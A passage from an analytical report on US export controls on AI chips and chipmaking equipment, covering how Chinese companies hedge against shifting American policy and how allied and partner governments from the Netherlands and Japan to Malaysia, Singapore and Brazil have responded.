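Large Chinese companies can pay for alternatives. Fifteen Chinese banks have pledged $18.9 billion towards a loan of almost $30 billion for ByteDance. Getting the chips is harder. The Huawei and Cambricon chips that Garcia Herrero compares with Nvidia's H100 perform about 55 to 75 percent worse, so a company would need about 2.2 to 4 of them to replace one H100. Huawei and Cambricon also have to compete with phone and car companies for the limited capacity of SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer.

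A buyer that can't replace all its Nvidia chips can still reduce its dependence on them. SemiAnalysis thinks Chinese developers may do more of their training at home and keep using data centres abroad to answer users' requests. That would make sense under the new rule, which hinders large training runs more than serving users. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have also reportedly hedged by ordering 3 million RTX Pro 5500 cards, which Nvidia can sell without a licence.

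Moving work to Huawei's chips is the more expensive hedge, because engineers have to adapt the software before the company gets any benefit. The company accepts slower chips and months of extra work as insurance against a letter from the U.S. government stopping its business. That insurance is worth more when the rules change often, even in years when the government allows sales.

It is hard to say how much of the hedging comes from American reversals, because Beijing also pushes Chinese companies to hedge. A Chinese company might have bought from Huawei even if American policy had never changed after October 2022. But the high prices of H200 servers on the unofficial market suggest that many buyers would still prefer Nvidia's chips.

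## How allied and partner governments respond

Chinese companies can hedge against American policy by ordering from Huawei. Governments friendly to the United States have some of the same reasons to hedge but fewer alternatives.

Washington presses the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea to limit what their companies sell to China or install there, because those companies make chipmaking equipment or run chip factories in China. Singapore, Malaysia, the Gulf states and many others buy American chips or host data centres that use them, and Washington wants their help keeping those chips away from Chinese companies.

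### How a change in Washington reaches other capitals

American controls on chipmaking equipment are fully effective only if other countries copy them. If BIS stops the Californian toolmaker Applied Materials from selling a machine to a Chinese factory, the factory may be able to buy a similar one from Tokyo Electron in Japan. To prevent this, the Japanese government has to write its own regulation, defend it to an industry that loses sales, and risk retaliation from Beijing. If Washington later relaxes its rule or gives it up in a negotiation, the Japanese regulation remains in force until Japan repeals it.

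A government whose companies only buy chips has no controls of its own to enact, because the licence requirement applies to the chips themselves. Its ministers may learn of the requirement at the same time as everyone else. BIS filed its November 2026 rule on a Monday, and the rule took effect that Thursday. Malaysia was apparently still waiting for official word on the Wednesday, when its trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said he would notify 117 approved data-centre projects once Washington had officially communicated its requirements, according to Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026).

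### The Netherlands and Japan

When BIS restricted sales of chipmaking equipment to China in October 2022, the most important suppliers outside the United States were ASML, the Dutch company that dominates lithography, and several Japanese companies. The American, Dutch and Japanese governments reached an understanding in January 2023 but published no text. Japan then began to require export licences for 23 types of equipment, and the Netherlands began to require them for ASML's more advanced immersion machines, which print circuits through a thin layer of water. Neither country's regulation named China. ASML had never been able to sell China its most advanced machines, which use extreme ultraviolet light, because the Dutch government had withheld the licence since 2019.

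| American step | Allied step | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022: first controls on chipmaking equipment | July 2023: Japan's licence requirement takes effect | 9 months |
| October 2022: the same controls | September 2023: the Dutch requirement takes effect | 11 months |
| November 2023: US rules reach some older ASML machines | September 2024: the Dutch government takes over licensing of those machines | 10 months |
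| December 2024: further controls on equipment | April 2025: the Netherlands adds measuring and inspection equipment | 4 months |

The delays gave Chinese factories time to take delivery of machines before the rules changed, and they had a strong reason to do so. China's share of ASML's system sales rose from 14 percent in 2022 to 29 percent in 2023, though ASML said that it was largely filling older orders for less advanced machines. Beijing also retaliated, announcing controls on gallium and germanium three days after the Dutch government published its regulation.

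In September 2024, American pressure led the Dutch government to match the US restriction on exports of ASML's older machines, partly because the Dutch wanted to regain control of their own exports. The United States had already claimed authority over these machines because they contained American parts, so ASML was applying to Washington for permission to export them. By adopting the same restriction, the Dutch government brought the decision back to The Hague.

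In December 2024 BIS used a similar method more openly. It extended the foreign direct product rule to more chipmaking equipment, but exempted equipment exported from the Netherlands, Japan and about 30 other countries, not including South Korea. A government that ran its own controls could thus keep the United States from regulating its companies' exports.

Nexperia shows what can happen when the United States changes policy after an ally has acted. Nexperia is a Dutch maker of simple chips for cars, and its Chinese owner, Wingtech, had been on the Entity List since December 2024. According to records that an Amsterdam court later released, American officials told the Dutch foreign ministry in June 2025 that a rule on affiliates was coming and that Nexperia would probably have to replace its Chinese chief executive to get an exemption. On 30 September, the day after the rule came into force,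 the Dutch economy minister took the power to block Nexperia's decisions. Days later China stopped exports from Nexperia's Chinese plants, and European carmakers began to run short of parts.

The United States suspended the affiliates rule after six weeks, on 10 November, as part of its truce with Beijing. The Dutch minister suspended his order nine days later. The Dutch government has always said that it acted because of bad management at Nexperia, not at Washington's request, and Washington used the truce talks to get the company's exports moving again. Even so, the American rule had made the matter urgent, and the Dutch government suffered the retaliation for its drastic step against a Chinese owner.

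### South Korea's factories in China

Samsung and SK Hynix, South Korea's two large memory-chip makers, produce a substantial share of their chips in China, in factories full of American equipment. The October 2022 controls could have stopped them from replacing worn-out machines. BIS first gave them one-year permissions. In October 2023 it made them "validated end users", a status with no expiry date that let them bring in approved equipment without individual licences. South Korea's presidential office said this ended the companies' biggest trade problem.

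On 29 August 2025, less than two years later, BIS announced that it would withdraw this permission. South Korea's president, Lee Jae-myung, had met President Trump in Washington four days earlier. A BIS official had told the companies in June that this might happen, and the change took effect only at the end of December. BIS described the old arrangement as a loophole that put American companies at a disadvantage. It said it would license the equipment needed to run existing factories but would not let the companies expand or upgrade them.

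BIS expected this to produce about 1,000 more licence applications a year. In late December, days before the deadline, Reuters reported that BIS had instead given each company a single approval for all of 2026. The companies must therefore predict which machines and parts they'll need over the coming year, which is hard because an unexpected breakdown can halt a production line. The arrangement also lets Washington change the terms every year.

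South Korea's response was mild. Its industry ministry stressed how much the global supply of chips depended on these factories and said it would keep talking to Washington. At a summit in South Korea two months after the withdrawal, Nvidia announced that the government and several of the country's largest companies would buy more than 260,000 of its chips. In December the government joined Japan and Singapore in signing the Pax Silica declaration, a non-binding American initiative to secure the AI supply chain. The loss of a supposedly permanent permission may have damaged South Korean trust, but the country still tied itself more closely to American technology.

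### What Washington asked of allies in 2026

The most demanding request of allies in 2026 came from Congress. The Match Act, in the negotiated defence bill, would press them to stop maintaining tools in Chinese chip factories. Without maintenance, equipment that Dutch and Japanese companies sold legally would gradually stop working, and the companies would lose years of income from maintenance contracts.

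The January 2023 understanding came from private talks in which each government could trade concessions. A statute gives American negotiators less room to compromise, but it may also be harder to reverse, which allies might value. A Dutch minister who agreed to end servicing would at least know that American negotiators couldn't give up their side of the bargain in the next round of talks with Beijing.

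The H200 arrangement makes the request harder to defend abroad. Washington is asking its allies to give up sales that would help China make advanced chips, while it licenses sales of finished American chips to China and collects 25 percent of the revenue. American officials can reply that the policies are consistent, because selling China chips that are a generation old keeps it dependent, while maintaining its factories helps it become independent. Allied companies would still lose sales to China while an American company profited from its own.

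The United States also made demands of chip buyers. The Bureau of Industry and Security wrote in its November rule that the Commerce Department would monitor "countries that tolerate evasion". Possible consequences include restrictions on their exports to the United States, new licence requirements and a lower status in the American export control system. The threat applies to all governments, including those that have no licence requirement yet.

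### The country tiers of January 2025

The AI Diffusion Rule, which would have limited chip exports to most of the world, put ten European Union member states among the closest allies and the other 17, including Poland, Portugal and Greece, in the middle tier, where national caps applied. The EU is a single market, so a company in Germany can normally send a server to Poland as easily as to another part of Germany, but under the rule that shipment to Poland could have needed American permission.

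On the day of the announcement, European Commission members Henna Virkkunen and Maroš Šefčovič expressed concern in a joint statement. They argued that the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk, and should be able to buy American chips without limits. Poland, which hosts about 10,000 American troops, objected as well. Switzerland and Israel were also in the middle tier.

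These protests probably had some influence on BIS's decision to abandon the rule in May 2025. Morrison Foerster lists partners and allies, along with industry, among those protesting at the time. BIS said in its press release that the rule would have damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status.

BIS dropped the rule after four months, before its caps took effect, so governments in the middle tier had little time to do more than protest. A month after the rule came out, the European Commission announced a €20 billion fund for "AI gigafactories", computing centres with about 100,000 advanced chips each. The rule may have strengthened the argument for them, but Europe was worried about its lack of computing power long before the rule.

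The EU moved closer to Washington in August 2025, when it said in a joint statement on trade that it intended to buy at least $40 billion of American AI chips and to adopt security requirements in line with US ones, to keep technology from leaking to "destinations of concern". It did so under the threat of tariffs. The new computing centres will therefore make European governments less dependent on American cloud companies, but no less dependent on American chips.

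### The Gulf agreements

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia gained the most from the end of the AI Diffusion Rule's country tiers. Exporters had needed a licence to send them advanced chips since 2023, and the rule would have added a cap. Two days after BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule, Trump and the UAE's president, Mohamed bin Zayed, presented plans in Abu Dhabi for a data-centre campus that would use up to five gigawatts. Reuters reported a preliminary agreement to let the UAE import 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year. The same week, Nvidia announced its first large sale to Humain, a Saudi state-owned AI company.

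According to the White House, the UAE promised in return to invest in American data centres at least as large and powerful as those in the UAE, and to align its national security regulations more closely with those of the United States, with strong protection against diversion.

Licences came more slowly than announcements. Microsoft said it received one for its Emirati data centres in September 2025. In November, six months after Trump's visit, the Commerce Department authorised G42, the UAE's leading AI company, and Humain to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips each, under security and reporting conditions. A GB300 performs about 15,000 trillion operations a second with 4-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 60,000. Each authorisation therefore comes to:

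35,000 × 60,000 = 2.1 billion TPP

One licence decision gave a single company more than two and a half times the 790 million TPP limit that the AI Diffusion Rule would have set on most of a country's purchases.

American influence over the UAE began before these agreements. G42 used to buy from Huawei and had invested in Chinese technology companies. In late 2023, shortly after the United States extended the controls to the Gulf, G42's chief executive said the company was phasing out Chinese hardware because it could not work with both sides. Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in April 2024. The UAE could choose either country's suppliers and afford to buy from them, so this is some of the best evidence that access to American chips can change how a foreign company behaves.

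The agreements also give other governments a reason to wait. The UAE and Saudi Arabia got better terms by negotiating with a new president than they would have had under the previous president's export rule. A government that dislikes its treatment may decide to offer investment and wait for an exception, especially if American rules change often.

### The five countries named in November 2026

The five countries that BIS singled out in November 2026 had already faced several changes in American policy. In 2024, for example, Malaysian-owned companies could import Nvidia's best chips without a licence. They expected to need one from May 2025, but learned two days before the deadline that they would not. Eighteen months later, they did need one.

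Within hours, two ministries in **Singapore** said in a joint statement that they were asking American officials how Singaporean companies could keep "trusted access" to chips. Garekar (2026), in *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports*, quotes them as saying that Singapore does not "condone companies using their association with Singapore" to get around other countries' laws. She points out that the rule exempts Amazon, Microsoft and Google from the new licences in Singapore, but not local companies. Two days after the announcement, the two governments agreed to follow up on arrangements for trusted access, according to CNA's *Singapore, US agree to follow up on arrangements* (2026).

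Singapore's cooperation has limits. AsiaOne's *Singapore can shape standard for trusted AI data centres* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Lawrence Wong offered to help the United States check how companies use their chips but said Singapore was not there to enforce other countries' export controls. He also said Singapore would make sure local businesses complied with such controls, so this limit may be smaller than it sounds. Singapore acts mainly under its own law. In February 2025 it charged three men with fraud for allegedly lying to suppliers about where servers would end up, which is a crime there whether or not the United States restricts the chips.

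Singapore's home affairs ministry said that the US Justice Department and the FBI had done little to help its investigations despite repeated requests, particularly in a case involving the American server maker Super Micro, according to Ng (2026), in *S’pore studying US chip export restrictions, seeking ‘trusted access’ for legitimate businesses*. If the complaint is accurate, the United States added Singapore to a list of diversion risks while neglecting its requests for evidence about diversion. On 1 December Jacob Helberg, the State Department's senior economic official, praised Singapore's cooperation and said the United States wanted it to shape the standard for trusted data centres.

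Speaking for **Malaysia**, Johari said on 18 November that data-centre operators should comply with the new restrictions (AsiaOne, *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules*, 2026). The same article puts investment in the country's data centres since 2021 at nearly $100 billion. A day later, a deputy minister said the government would review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports with the help of customs (Alhadjri and Zain, *Malaysia to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, says deputy minister*, 2026).

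By 1 December Malaysia's government had told data centres not to do business with Megaspeed, which the United States had added to its trade blacklist in November along with six affiliates. Johari also asked the United States for a list of the companies that import Nvidia's chips into Malaysia, because his officials could not enforce rules on buyers they did not know. The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026) reports that he wants to track shipments in a public registry.

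The request exposes a weakness in Malaysia's own controls. Since July 2025, Malaysia has required a permit for American AI chips that leave the country or pass through it. Customs officers can't easily notice that 1,000 chips left without a permit if nobody recorded their arrival. Nvidia and the server makers have part of that information, and BIS will collect more of it through licence applications, so sharing it would be an easy way for Washington to improve enforcement.

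Malaysia's prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, told parliament on the same day that Malaysia would accept American conditions on American companies but would not stop companies from China or elsewhere from investing and making chips for their own markets. The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026) quotes him as saying "we have no other choice" if Malaysia wants to advance its chip and electronics industries. But he described a condition that American companies may export the chips they make in Malaysia only to the United States, while the November rule concerns chips going into Malaysia. He may have been referring to a separate demand in trade talks, so his speech is better evidence of Malaysia's general attitude than of its position on the rule.

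**Thailand** was the most accommodating. Its vice-minister for commerce, Kirida Bhaopichitr, told CNBC that the government was prepared for the rule, did not want Thailand to become a hub for sending American goods on to China, and would scrutinise data centres more closely (Ang, 2026, *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’*). The same article reports that officials in **Indonesia** raided the local Megaspeed subsidiary earlier in 2026, as part of an inquiry that the FBI had requested, and found server racks without their processors. The Indonesian government responded to the November rule by asking industry how it would affect operations and investment.

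In July an Indonesian deputy minister complained that other countries were using their control of key technologies as a weapon (Juwita, *Indonesia 'nowhere' in global AI supply chain, deputy minister says*, 2026). By December the United States was saying it was ready to establish secure export cooperation on AI with Indonesia (Antara News, *US ready to build secure AI export framework with Indonesia*, 2026).

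**Brazil** is an unusual choice because it is far from the smuggling routes of South-East Asia. According to The Brazilian Report's *Washington makes Brazil ask permission for AI chips* (2026), BIS did not explain the choice, but the most likely reason is a very large data centre that TikTok, which ByteDance founded, plans to build at the port of Pecém. BIS exempted recommender systems, which choose the videos TikTok shows its users, only from the control on remote access, so shipments of advanced chips to Brazil would still need a licence.

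Queiroz (2026) points out in *EUA restringem venda de chips ao Brasil por suspeita de desvio* that the requirement could also affect a supercomputer that the Brazilian government plans to buy and the private data centres it encourages through a tax scheme. The government said it was assessing the impact. It has been more combative about American tariffs, asking the World Trade Organization to investigate them. The United States blocked that request on 24 November, but Brazil plans to repeat it in December, when a single country can no longer block it.

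The chip rule came during that dispute. *Governo Trump restringe venda de chips e ataca agronegócio do Brasil* (Galão, 2026) reports that Trump also told the Philippines to stop buying Brazilian food, and that analysts think the chip restriction may be only the beginning. If Brazilian officials believe Washington listed their country because of a political quarrel, they have little reason to think stricter checks on data centres would get it off the list.

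### Whether instability weakens cooperation

Changes in what governments buy, build or forbid are a better test of lost trust than their complaints. Complaints are weak evidence because governments complain about most trade restrictions, even stable ones.

Delay is the clearest sign that changes in American policy affect how allies respond. In July 2024 the Biden administration was pressing the Netherlands and Japan to restrict servicing and further sales of chipmaking equipment. Bloomberg reported that the two governments saw little reason to change their policies with an American presidential election a few months away. Waiting makes sense for an ally that expects the request to change. But the two governments had also taken most of a year to act in 2023, when American policy was steadily tightening. ASML and Tokyo Electron earn a great deal in China, which would make any Dutch or Japanese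 government slow to restrict their business there.

There is less evidence that governments are turning to Chinese chips. In May 2025 a Malaysian deputy minister announced that Malaysia would be the first country to use Huawei's Ascend chips in a national AI system, with 3,000 of them by 2026. Her office withdrew the statement the next day, and the trade ministry said the project was private. A week earlier, BIS had warned companies around the world about using Ascend chips. Huawei also has little to offer. Bloomberg reported in July 2025 that it was proposing to sell a few thousand older chips in the UAE, Saudi Arabia and Thailand, while the UAE was expecting hundreds of thousands from Nvidia.

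Most of the new local controls follow American wishes. Malaysia introduced its permit requirement two months after BIS dropped the AI Diffusion Rule, when American policy was especially unclear. In a trade agreement that October, it also committed to aligning with American export controls. In February 2026 the US Supreme Court struck down the emergency tariffs that had pushed Malaysia into that agreement, but nine months later the Malaysian government was still telling data centres to follow a new American rule. Malaysia still faced the threat of other tariffs and of losing access to chips.

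Dependence explains the behaviour of chip buyers better than trust does. No close substitute for Nvidia's chips is available in large quantities, and Washington can stop the supply within days. A government that depends on these chips will comply whether American policy is steady or erratic, so its compliance is very weak evidence of how much it trusts Washington.

Distrust would more likely affect help that the United States can't easily compel. In 2025 BIS had only about a dozen export control officers stationed abroad, so it relies on local police and customs officers to find shell companies and visit warehouses. Those officers can work slowly without their government ever refusing to help. Singapore's complaint about the FBI suggests this could happen, but Singapore has continued its investigations, and there is no public case of a government withholding help because American policy had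 changed too often.

The toolmaking countries have more freedom to refuse, because American companies cannot replace ASML's lithography machines. But their freedom is also limited, because ASML makes its light sources in San Diego and sells to American chipmakers. If the Match Act becomes law, the Dutch and Japanese governments will have to decide whether to stop their companies from servicing machines in China while the United States can still license H200 sales there. A long delay could reflect a loss of trust, but ASML's income from maintenance would be a simpler explanation.
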